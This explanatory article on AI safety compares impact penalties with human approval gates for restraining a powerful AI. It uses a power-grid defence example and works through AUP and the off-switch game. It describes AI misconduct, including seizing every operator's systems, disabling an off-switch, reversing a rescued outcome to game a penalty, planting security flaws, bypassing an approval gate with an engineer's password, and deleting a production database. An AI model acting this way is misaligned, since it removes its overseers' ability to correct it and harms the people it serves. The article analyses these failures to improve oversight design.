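# Human approval of high-impact AI actions as an alternative to impact penalties

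## What are the two ways to restrain an AI that may have to act on a large scale?

One proposed safeguard for artificial intelligence (AI) is to require human approval for high-impact actions. The AI may act freely on small matters, but it must get a person's explicit permission before taking any action whose estimated effect on the world exceeds a set level. The main alternative is an impact penalty, a term in the AI's objective that subtracts value in proportion to how much its actions change the world. Both ideas come from research on AI systems that might become far more capable than the people who run them.

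Both restraints are meant to address the risk that an AI could pursue a harmless goal by harmful means. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that a powerful AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or make paperclips by taking control of the Earth's resources. The standard remedy is to write the forbidden outcomes into the goal, but the list has to grow with the AI's power. Limiting the size of the AI's effects looks easier. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, that many catastrophic outcomes "can be seen as side effects", and that a general heuristic such as low impact might be easier to capture than human values.

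This reasoning works well for a spam filter, because an enormous effect on the world would almost certainly be a mistake. It works much less well for a protective AI, meaning one assigned to prevent large-scale harm. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser can deflect it. An AI that aims the laser changes the planet's future by sending a few coordinates. Armstrong and Levinstein raise this case themselves and concede that a single low-impact AI would not do the job.

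The same AI can also be wrong about the asteroid, which may be an instrument fault or may be on course to miss. A high-impact action against a threat that is not real, or does not warrant it, is a wrongful intervention and can do as much damage as a failure to act. A restraint on a protective AI therefore has to allow some very large actions and stop others of about the same size.

### The basic terms

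Impact is how much an action changes the world, or what people can still do in it, compared with a stated baseline, usually what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. A tiny physical change can greatly reduce what people can do. If an AI quietly changes every password in a hospital, for example, the staff can no longer run it. Some measures are based on abilities for this reason, though usually the AI's own. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* describes one that penalizes the AI when its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals changes, relative to a baseline action such as doing nothing. The true goal is hard to write down but probably correlates with many others, so preserving the AI's ability to pursue those should tend to preserve its ability to pursue the true goal too.

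The baseline matters a great deal for a protective AI. If the AI does nothing, the asteroid hits, and compared with that outcome, saving the planet is a very large change.

A side effect is a change that the task did not call for. A cure for cancer lowers hospital incomes and raises the world's population, and nobody wants an AI to cancel out either result. But people would want an AI to prevent a release of radioactivity during the shutdown of a nuclear plant. Both examples come from *low impact*, a page on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles where Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI alignment. According to the page, it is difficult, though perhaps possible, to separate the two kinds of side effect using a general measure of impact that doesn't rely on some judgement about which changes are good.

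An approval gate is a rule that holds an AI's action until a person, the reviewer, approves or refuses it. The gate applies when the action's estimated impact is above a set level, called the impact threshold. The estimate is made before the reviewer is asked, and its source, the impact estimator, can be the AI itself, a separate model, a set of fixed rules or other people. The rule is enforced outside the AI's objective, by other software or a physical switch that blocks the action until the reviewer decides, so the AI does not have to value approval for the gate to hold.

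### A price and a permission

A city that wants fewer demolitions can tax each building that an owner tears down, or it can require a permit. An owner with enough to gain will pay the tax and demolish without anyone at city hall looking at the building. If a permit is required, the owner still weighs the gain when deciding whether to apply, but the city decides whether the building can be torn down.

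An impact penalty works like a tax. The designers choose how to measure impact and how heavily it counts. The AI then decides alone, weighing what each plan achieves against its impact and carrying out the plan that scores best. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the AI itself calculates the penalty, using its own probability estimates, and they worry about an AI that modifies the part of itself that makes those estimates.

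The gate resembles the permit. The AI's calculation produces a proposal, and somebody else decides.

Penalties and approval gates use human judgement at different times. Designers set a penalty in advance and in general terms, for situations they have to imagine. A reviewer judges one case as it arises, and may know things about it that the AI does not. But a penalty has practical advantages. It works at machine speed, without a reviewer on duty. It also applies to every action, including small ones, so the AI has a reason to choose the lower-impact of two ways to do a job. A gate alone gives no such reason, because it allows any action below the threshold.

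A clever AI could also exploit either arrangement. An impact penalty favors plans that score as low-impact even though their effects are large. If the AI instead needs human approval, and its objective rewards getting its plans carried out, it gains by making its requests persuasive. Yudkowsky's page on low impact describes an early form of this approval problem. If programmers can formally exempt certain consequences from the penalty, they need a way to build an AI that does not prefer to have consequences exempted. Otherwise, it may steer towards consequences that the programmers would exempt by mistake.

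### Where the two ideas came from

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sketched the penalty in a blog post, *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*. He imagined a "master" AI that writes the source code of a second AI and sends it down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The world in which the code is erased is the baseline. The master AI pursues its goal minus a penalty for how much the world in which the code survives differs from that baseline. Armstrong proposed to measure the difference with many unrelated statistics, such as national incomes and the volume of sewage pumped through each city. In the first objection, a reader argued in the comments that a huge penalty over the state of the world would make an AI exert enormous power, because it would deploy technology on a massive scale to force events back to the course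 they would have taken without it.

Armstrong and Levinstein turned the sketch into a formal proposal. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. One of their measures compares that world with the one in which the AI runs, using millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing at least some of these variables. They also recognized that the proposal restricts too much, since people want a low *negative* impact, and they devoted a good part of the paper to ways of allowing selected large effects.

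The approval gate has a different origin, in Yudkowsky's writing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to work across most intellectual fields. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that carries out a series of human orders, each limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a "genie", as opposed to a "sovereign" that pursues long-term goals on its own. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. It needs no more power than its tasks require, and describing how to perform one task safely might be simpler than describing everything people value. Its users can also answer questions before and during the work, though Yudkowsky notes in passing that this requires the AI to recognise when it should ask.

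He also warns of what he calls moral hazard, the temptation people face for as long as they command a powerful genie. An approval gate has the same problem, because it restrains the AI but not the reviewer.

*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016, on Arbital) illustrates the problem with an AI ordered to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI should *just* do that. It should not paint everything pink to be sure of catching every car, use nanotechnology that goes on copying itself afterwards, or alter people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour. One requirement is that the AI ask its user before it develops any new technology or takes any new resources for the job, so the need for approval depends on the kind of action. A later requirement depends instead on the size of the impact, and the agent is to "avoid all big impacts, or check all big impacts with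 the user".

Penalty and approval were thus two uses for the same measure from early on. Yudkowsky's low-impact page describes approval as a fallback. If nobody can design a penalty that distinguishes welcome consequences from unwelcome ones, operators could still use a sound measure to see every large effect of a plan, sorted by size. This requires less of the measure, which only has to detect large effects, because people can judge whether those effects are good.

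Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments to *Task-directed AGI* that human involvement in every medium- or long-term decision "will rapidly become impractical". The problem gets worse when the people need advice from other AI systems that must also stop and ask. He proposed instead an AI that predicts what its user would say and consults the real user only occasionally. Yudkowsky replied that an AI which avoids needless effects and reports the large ones it expects is probably much easier to build than one whose predictions of harm need no checking. Neither had a working system to support his position, so the exchange didn't settle the question. Requiring approval only above a threshold of impact partly answers Christiano's objection, because it limits how often the AI has to ask, but how fully depends on where the threshold is set.

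### The approval gate that people already use

Approval gates are now widely used in coding agents, which are programs built on language models that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that its agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or modified files. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the application enforces the rules outside the model, and they cover particular tools, commands, file paths and internet domains. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists "Approval Gate" as a standard design, in which the system classifies actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do.

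Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found two extremes. Four of the five relied at least some of the time on frequent requests to the user. Otherwise, they tended to use automatic review that users could barely see or control. In one case the Claude chatbot, with a tool set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, so such a setting does not guarantee that a person sees the request.

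Reviewers scrutinize approval requests less as the requests accumulate, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August an automated check would replace most approval prompts for new sessions on several of its plans, partly because users seemed to approve by reflex.

This record is the best available evidence on how people behave when asked to approve an AI's actions, but only part of it applies to a protective AI. Coding prompts are frequent and mostly concern routine commands, and Anthropic's controlled comparison of human and automated review took place in a test environment where the testers had no project of their own to lose. A protective AI would rarely ask for approval, its requests would concern actions with few precedents, and its reviewer might be a trained person on duty. The coding data may therefore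 exaggerate how inattentive such a reviewer would be. The data may also understate how hard the review would be, because a plan to halt an unfolding disaster is longer than a shell command and may leave less time for a decision than a programmer usually has. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### An AI that guards a power grid

An AI might be protecting a national power grid that several companies operate from separate control rooms when a cyberattack enters one company's systems and starts spreading to the others. The AI could respond in four ways. It could reroute electricity along other lines, which engineers can reverse quickly. It could isolate one substation from the network. It could black out a region of two million people for six hours, so that the attack has no live equipment there to damage. Or it could seize control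 of every company's systems and run the whole grid itself until the danger has passed.

The blackout is the most visible of the four actions. Traffic lights fail, hospitals switch to generators, and some people will probably be harmed. The alarm could also be false, in which case the blackout would wrongly cut power to two million people. The seizure might not interrupt power at all, but it removes every operator's ability to run the grid or overrule the AI, so it may be the largest of the four under the second half of the definition of impact.

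A penalty on impact would have to be small enough to let this AI black out the region when it must, yet large enough to keep it from seizing the operators' systems, and there may be no such penalty. If a person decides instead, something has to recognise both actions as large before they happen, even though seizing the systems would leave the lights on. The engineer who receives the request may have approved many reroutings without seeing one go wrong, and so may not read this one. Even if she reads it closely, she may be unable to tell whether the AI has understood the attack. She may also be asleep while the attack reaches the next control room, and then the outcome depends on what the AI is allowed to do without an answer. The operator can combine the two methods. A penalty might keep the AI's plans small enough that few requests reach the engineer, or it might keep the AI from proposing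 a blackout that she would have approved.

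## What does an impact penalty do when the job requires a large effect?

Armstrong and Levinstein write the objective of an AI with an impact penalty as:

U = u − μR

U is a plan's total score, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest U. The first term, u, is how well the plan achieves the assigned goal, such as filtering spam or stopping a cyberattack. R is the plan's impact compared with the baseline. The weight μ (mu) is how much benefit is needed to justify one unit of impact. If μ is 2, for example, a plan that adds 10 units of impact must add more than 20 units of benefit to raise U.

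Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on the task utility u but none on the impact penalty R. Without that limit, an AI that makes paperclips could justify any amount of disruption by making enough paperclips. They also want the AI to be able to get close to the limit easily, so that further disruption gains it almost nothing. This works for paperclips, because a modest number is enough, but it helps less with an AI meant to deflect an asteroid, because a modest effect would not save the planet.

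### Two ways to measure impact

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate R. Two later proposals defined R precisely enough for software to compute it, at least in small simulated worlds.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how much an agent's actions reduce its ability to reach other states of its world. A state is a full description of that world at one moment, including the position of every object. The calculation starts from two states, the one the agent has produced and the baseline state. For every possible state s, the software works out how easily the agent could get there from each of the two. This reachability score is 1 if the agent is already in s, falls as the number of steps grows, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The impact is the average loss:

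R = average over all states s of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s now, 0)

Suppose a world has 100 states, an unbroken vase appears in 50 of them, and the agent can reach them all. If the agent smashes the vase, it can never reach those 50 states again, so R is 0.5 if we ignore travel time. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act. Once the agent has broken one vase, that penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more.

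Some jobs require irreversible acts. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They propose weighting the penalty so that it outweighs the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase, but not the large reward for making the omelette.

The second measure is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, base on goals instead of states. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and have nothing to do with its job. Through trial and error, the agent learns a Q-value for each goal and action. This is an estimate of the total reward it could collect if it took that action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Before acting, the agent compares the Q-values for the action with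 those for doing nothing:

R = sum over auxiliary goals of |Q(action) − Q(nothing)| ÷ sum over auxiliary goals of Q(nothing)

An agent might have two auxiliary goals, each with a Q-value of 10 when it does nothing. If an action changes these values to 4 and 12, the differences are 6 and 2. Their total of 8, divided by the original total of 20, gives an impact of 0.4. The division keeps the result from depending on the units the designers chose for the goals.

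The rise from 10 to 12 is penalized even though it is an improvement. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the switch increases its abilities compared with doing nothing. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize this. But if a cyberattack is about to disable a protective AI, any successful defence also increases the AI's abilities compared with doing nothing, and the formula doesn't distinguish between attackers and operators. Krakovna and colleagues note more generally that penalizing gains can obstruct desirable change more than penalizing losses does.

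### Rescues and the baseline

An impact penalty with a poorly chosen baseline can make an agent reverse the result it was rewarded for. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulation in which a vase rides a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the penalty keeps counting the intact vase as a deviation, because the vase is broken in that world. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. A protective AI with the same flaw might deflect an asteroid and then cause an equivalent disaster.

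Both teams avoid this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for the rescue once and gains nothing by reversing it. But this baseline is unreliable when doing nothing is itself dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, a protective AI in an emergency isn't penalized for any damage that the disaster would have caused anyway.

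### What the experiments found

The early tests used gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. Turner and colleagues set five problems, in which the agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, returning a rescued vase to the conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. An ordinary learning agent failed the first three. An AUP agent that could plan ahead with a perfect model of its world passed all five, but a version without such a model still disabled the off-switch. As few as five random auxiliary goals produced cautious behaviour.

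Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase problems in that comparison, though Turner and colleagues attributed this to its baseline and to the fact that it ignores gains. With the stepwise baseline, it did as well as AUP in Krakovna and colleagues' own conveyor-belt and box tests. But calculating it exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in anything larger than a gridworld.

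SafeLife is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the test, concluded that measures such as AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, derived automatically from random exploration. They counted damage to green cell patterns, which the agent's reward did not account for.

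The effect of attainable utility preservation (AUP), an impact penalty, varied by task. On a simple building task, the AUP agent caused 28% as much damage as the same learning algorithm without a penalty. When new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% as much damage and earned 11% more reward. On a building task with more green cells, it caused 63% as much damage and earned less reward. On a task that involved removing cells, AUP prevented only a quarter of the damage, while a crude penalty on any change from the starting state prevented much more. With a large enough penalty weight, the AUP agent stopped moving.

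None of these jobs required a large effect. The agent could succeed while leaving nearly everything else alone, so the experiments are evidence that penalties can reduce collateral damage, but not that they can lead an agent to choose the right large intervention.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Research on side effects has since turned to agents built on language models, often with methods other than a penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied side effects by testing finished agents. Others have built guards that block tool calls from outside the model, or labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. In the paper's own experiments with small models, training against bad tool calls gave no improvement beyond that from further training on good ones. Training against bad calls differs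 from an impact penalty, which the agent weighs each time it chooses an action, but both discourage bad actions.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a closer descendant of AUP. A strong agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. Weaker models then score the same actions and a cautious default. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between their scores for it and their scores for the default. The system subtracts the weighted penalty from each action's usefulness score and picks the action with the highest result.

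Their main addition is a method for setting the weight while the system runs:

new weight = old weight + step size × (observed harm − target rate of harm)

The weight rises after a harmful action and gradually falls after harmless ones. In a coding test, the strong agent sometimes had hidden instructions to plant security flaws. Without a penalty, 55% of the accepted solutions contained a planted flaw and 29% of all solutions passed the project's tests. With a target of 5%, the flaw rate fell to 5.0% and the pass rate fell to 14.3%. Always choosing the default gave a pass rate of 12%, which is only slightly worse.

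The method suits a long series of similar tasks. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and a protective AI can't learn the right weight by making several wrongful interventions. Their guarantee also assumes that the default action causes no harm, which isn't true of doing nothing during a real attack on a power grid.

### Lowering μ until the AI acts

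Designers who don't know the right weight could start with one so high that the AI does nothing, then gradually reduce it until the AI does something useful. Turner and colleagues suggest that this would "seemingly" work for AUP. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, which leaves the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so its impact is also 1. Designers can therefore calculate that the agent will never finish if the weight is above 1. If the weight is very low, the agent begins to push the crate into the corner. Between these extremes there is a range of weights at which it does the job safely.

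Armstrong and Levinstein warn that, for a powerful AI, there might be no value of μ, the penalty's weight, at which it is both useful and safe. The designers could reduce μ a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next reduction could make it behave dangerously. Nobody knows how large a reduction is safe, and the AI's inaction so far doesn't help predict what it will do first.

They also doubt that a small useful effect is always available. If people can tell that a powerful AI has acted, that knowledge alone could influence economic policy or the future development of AI. An AI able to predict those consequences would have to count them, so every useful action might have a large R, however modest the task.

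### The asteroid and the two AIs

A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser at the asteroid, because the large effect is the purpose of the job. Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy uses two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. The designers build Alice to care only about what would happen if Bob were switched off. The laser would then miss, so Alice can give the correct horizontal coordinate without changing much. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Both are almost certainly on, however, and their answers together deflect the asteroid. Neither has a reason to hide something dangerous in its answer or to take over the world, because that would be a large effect even with the other AI switched off.

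The remedy depends on the AIs not interacting. If Alice and Bob were mobile robots, each would see that the other was on but would have to act as if it were off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that the robots' behaviour would then become undefined. They considered having each AI learn a general concept of low impact that it could apply even when the other is on. But Alice could learn the concept "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on", which counts as low impact because Alice only considers the case where Bob is off. Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude such concepts.

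The job must also divide into parts that have no effect on their own, as a pair of coordinates does. Defending a power grid is harder to divide this way, because the AIs would have to respond to an attack as it changed, and each would see what the other had done to the network.

The two AIs also don't protect against a false alarm, because they only supply the aim after somebody has decided that the asteroid is real and that the laser should hit it. There would be no protection either if the designers exempted the deflection from the penalty by name.

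### The penalty applied to the power grid

In this invented example, an AI that guards a power grid can reroute electricity, isolate a substation, black out a region or seize control of every company's systems. The blackout is the right response to a real attack. Seizing control stops slightly more of the attack, because the AI can then coordinate the whole defence. Its measured impact is only slightly higher than the blackout's, because the power stays on. The table gives each action's benefit and impact, followed by its score at four values of μ, with the best score in each column in bold.

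| Action | u | R | μ = 1 | μ = 3 | μ = 10 | μ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Reroute | 20 | 1 | 19 | 17 | **10** | −5 |
| Isolate | 50 | 5 | 45 | **35** | 0 | −75 |
| Blackout | 100 | 40 | 60 | −20 | −300 | −900 |
| Seizure | 110 | 45 | **65** | −25 | −340 | −1,015 |

No value of μ gives the blackout the highest score. It scores higher than seizure only if 100 − 40μ exceeds 110 − 45μ, which requires μ above 2, but it scores higher than isolation only if 100 − 40μ exceeds 50 − 5μ, which requires μ below about 1.43.

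If the designers start with a high μ and lower it, the AI does nothing until μ reaches 20. It then reroutes electricity until μ reaches 7.5, isolates the substation until 1.5, and seizes the whole grid below that. The AI behaves modestly at every setting above 1.5, but one small reduction then makes it skip the blackout and take the worst action available, which is the jump that Armstrong and Levinstein feared.

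The result depends on the numbers. If the blackout's benefit were 103 instead of 100, the AI would choose it for μ between 1.4 and about 1.51. The designers would still have to find that narrow range without knowing the true figures, and a slightly different attack could shift or eliminate the range.

### A measure that tracks power

A defender of penalties can reply that the impact measure is wrong. A seizure takes control of the grid away from every human operator, so an impact of 45 is far too low. If the measure took account of power and gave the seizure an R of 200, the blackout would score higher than the seizure when μ is above about 0.06, and higher than isolation when μ is below about 1.43. The AI would choose correctly anywhere in that wide range, so the designers could be wrong about μ by a factor of several without causing a disaster.

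AUP is a step towards such a measure, because an AI that controls the whole grid can pursue almost any auxiliary goal more effectively. Another candidate is empowerment, which measures how much control an agent's actions give it over the future state of its world. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) develops a way to measure empowerment in language-model agents, but uses it to test capability rather than as a penalty.

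But the AI's own power is only part of what matters. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could destroy one object and replace it with another without changing its empowerment. Similarly, a blackout harms two million people but may leave the AI with about as much control as before. If a power-based measure gave the blackout an R of 2, the AI would prefer it to isolating one substation at any value of μ, even when the attack was probably a false alarm.

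A good measure therefore has to rate the seizure as far worse than the blackout, and the blackout as bad enough to need a strong reason. To do this, it must separate acceptable large effects from unacceptable ones, but a general measure of impact was supposed to make much of that judgement unnecessary.

Even with the improved figures, μ also determines how sure the AI must be that the attack is real. If each action's benefit is proportional to the probability of a real attack, while its impact stays the same, the AI prefers the blackout to isolation when that probability is above 0.7 × μ. The threshold for cutting power to two million people is therefore 7% when μ is 0.1 and 70% when μ is 1. Both weights pass the earlier test, in which the attack was certain. The AI also supplies the probability, so the penalty will not prevent a wrongful intervention if the AI misreads a faulty sensor as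 near-certain proof of an attack.

### Plans that nobody thought to ask about

Even with the poor measure, an approval gate with an impact threshold of 30 would hold both the blackout and the seizure for a person to decide.

A penalty also guides the AI's choices below that threshold. Suppose the AI has two ways to reroute electricity, one with a benefit of 20 and an impact of 1, the other with a benefit of 21 and an impact of 8. With only the gate, the AI would take the more disruptive route for one extra unit of benefit. With μ at 0.5, the scores are 19.5 and 17, so the AI takes the gentler route. It can make thousands of such choices a day without an engineer's approval.

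An impact penalty also doesn't require designers to foresee each kind of damage. In the crate test, nobody told the AUP agent that crates mattered or that corners were a problem. It took the longer path because a wedged crate would have interfered with goals that Turner and colleagues generated at random. A reviewer can refuse a harmful plan only if it reaches her, but a penalty can lead the AI to drop such a plan before anyone has thought to make a rule about it.

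## How does an approval gate work, and when is asking worth it?

In the power-grid example, the AI has detected what looks like a cyberattack and plans to black out a region. It can't operate the circuit breakers directly. It has to submit its commands to a separate program that runs the gate, listing exactly which breakers to open, in what order, when and for how long.

The program gets an estimate of the impact, which is only as accurate as the estimator that produced it. If the estimate is 40 and the threshold is 30, the program holds the commands. If the AI had proposed isolating one substation, with an estimated impact of 5, the program would have sent the commands on without asking anyone.

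The engineer on duty then receives a request. A useful request includes the sensor readings and network logs behind the alarm, so she can check the AI's conclusion. In it, the AI also states which smaller measures it considered, what it expects to happen if she refuses, how operators would restore the power, and how soon she must answer for the blackout to help. She can approve the plan, refuse it or ask for more information.

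The engineer's approval should cover only the commands she saw. The program can compute a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and recompute it just before sending the commands. If the AI has added a breaker, the codes differ and the program requires a new approval. Approvals should also expire. The engineer may have agreed at ten past two because of the state of the network then, and the attack may be over by three o'clock.

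The program then records the request, the evidence, the estimate, the decision and the result in a log that the AI cannot edit. Operators can later compare the predicted impact with the actual impact and look for approved requests that should have been refused.

### After a refusal

When the engineer refuses, the program discards the commands. The AI can still take any action below the threshold, such as isolating the substation, and it can propose a smaller plan.

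An AI should not be able to get a rejected plan approved just by asking again. If a reviewer stops a bad plan nine times out of ten, and judges it afresh each time, an AI that submits the plan ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The gate can attach the earlier refusal to the new request and require new evidence, but this needs some way to recognise that the two plans are essentially the same. The fingerprint can't do this, because a trivial change to the plan produces a new code.

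A refusal is also more useful with a reason. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents planning tasks in which only a human operator knew certain facts, such as when a driver had to be back. In 79 sessions with 19 participants, 43% of people's replies to an incorrect plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. Similarly, if the engineer just says no, the AI can't tell whether she thinks the alarm is false or knows that a hospital's generator is broken, so its next proposal may have the same fault.

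### The designs in use

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, as of April 2026. Fifteen of them ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent works. This gives the user control over each sensitive step, but one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

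A person could instead approve a whole plan at the start. This needs fewer prompts and lets the reviewer see how the steps fit together, which is hard to do from a series of single commands. But Wang and colleagues note that new sub-goals emerge during a task and that agents have to replan as conditions change. The agent must then either ask again whenever it departs from the plan or work under an approval loose enough to allow departures, in which case the person is no longer approving exact actions.

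Sixteen of the 21 systems let users set boundaries, such as which folders or parts of a network the agent can reach. A sandbox is a closed environment that enforces such limits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes several layers of containment, from restrictions on file and network access to caps on spending and requests to outside services. These layers are partly meant to guard against actions that are safe individually but dangerous in combination. A gate that checks one action at a time can miss such combinations.

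An AI that protects a power grid has to operate real breakers, so it can't work entirely inside a sandbox, but a fixed limit on how many substations it can disconnect in an hour would still help. Such limits tend to loosen with use. Wang and colleagues found that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's permissions and that no system had a principled way to narrow them again. They cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent made by Replit deleted a production database. The sandbox settings had given it write access to live systems during a development task.

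Risk-based screening sorts actions before a person sees them. In the framework's version, some rules block dangerous actions outright, others let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. Wang and colleagues found no production system with screening that adapts to risk. That finding may be out of date, since the automated check that Anthropic made the default in Claude Code in August is at least close to such a design.

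An impact threshold is a simple form of screening, but it includes no rule that blocks an action outright. A grid operator might want such a rule against seizing control of every company's systems, since perhaps no single engineer should be able to approve that.

### Gates that the AI cannot skip

The surrounding software can enforce a gate, or the gate can be an instruction that the AI is expected to follow. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows an agent to read only the files in one project folder. Software can check every attempt against that rule, whatever the agent intends. But many systems also let users write policies in ordinary language, which the agent itself interprets. Wang and colleagues consider this no better than asking the agent to promise to behave.

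An AI might break such a promise because it loses track of the instruction during a long task, because an attacker has hidden text in a file claiming that the user already agreed, or because it judges the action so obviously right that nobody needs to be asked. A good result for one model also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour from the next. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Later that month, it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within scope, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

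OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then the company had paused and resumed training its most capable systems, but it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Unlike an instruction to stay offline, that restriction doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

Enforcement works only if every route to the outside world passes through the gate. If the grid AI has an engineer's password, it can bypass the gate by opening the breakers from her account. The AI also writes most of the request, so the reviewer may get a misleading case even if the AI cannot bypass the gate.

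### What an answer is worth

Asking takes time and attention, and sometimes the answer isn't worth it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses this choice mathematically. A robot aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. An approval request has the same structure, with a refusal in place of the off-switch.

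Let U be the action's value to the person, compared with not taking it. Without asking, the robot should act if the expected value, E[U], is above zero and otherwise do nothing, so its best result is max(E[U], 0). A perfectly informed person would allow the action whenever U is positive and stop it whenever U is negative. On average, this yields E[max(U, 0)]. The value of asking is the difference:

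Value of asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

For example, the blackout might have an 80% chance of being worth +100, because it stops a real attack, and a 20% chance of being worth −200, because the alarm is false. If the AI just acts, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. If a perfect reviewer decides, the blackout happens only when the attack is real, and the expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80, so asking is worth 40.

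If the reviewer is perfect and asking has no downside, this value is never negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information cannot make a decision worse on average. Even a confident robot has a reason to wait if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

But the reason to ask gets weaker as the AI becomes more confident. If the chance of a real attack is 99%, acting yields 97 and asking a perfect reviewer yields 99, so asking adds only 2. This is dangerous if the AI is overconfident. Suppose the true chance is 80%, the AI believes it is 99%, and the delay reduces the payoff by 5. The AI will calculate that it shouldn't ask, although asking would really add 40 before subtracting the 5 for delay. An enforced gate with an impact threshold avoids this mistake, because any action above the threshold needs approval however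 sure the AI is.

Designers could instead make the AI less certain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the AI's incentive to defer, but beyond a certain point it makes the AI less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, in which an AI that is too uncertain asks so readily that it becomes inefficient, while one that is too certain, and knows that the person is irrational, has less incentive to let the person switch it off.

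### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers approve some bad plans and refuse some good ones. The general formula accounts for this with π(U), the probability that the reviewer approves a plan whose value is U:

Value of asking = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the engineer approves every good plan but stops only 13.6% of the bad ones, the rate in one test of human reviewers. She lets through the other 86.4%, so the expected value with her review is 80 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 200, or about 45.4, compared with 40 without asking. Her review adds about 5.4, so asking is not worthwhile if the burden of asking is greater than that. A little excess caution would also cancel the benefit, because refusing 7% of the good plans would lose 5.6.

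The next table gives the value of asking each reviewer at three levels of confidence. The plan is still worth +100 if the attack is real and −200 if it is not.

| Chance that the attack is real | Best result without asking | Value of asking a perfect reviewer | Value of asking one who stops 13.6% of bad plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 (do nothing) | 60 | −9.1 |
| 80% | 40 (act) | 40 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 97 (act) | 2 | 0.3 |

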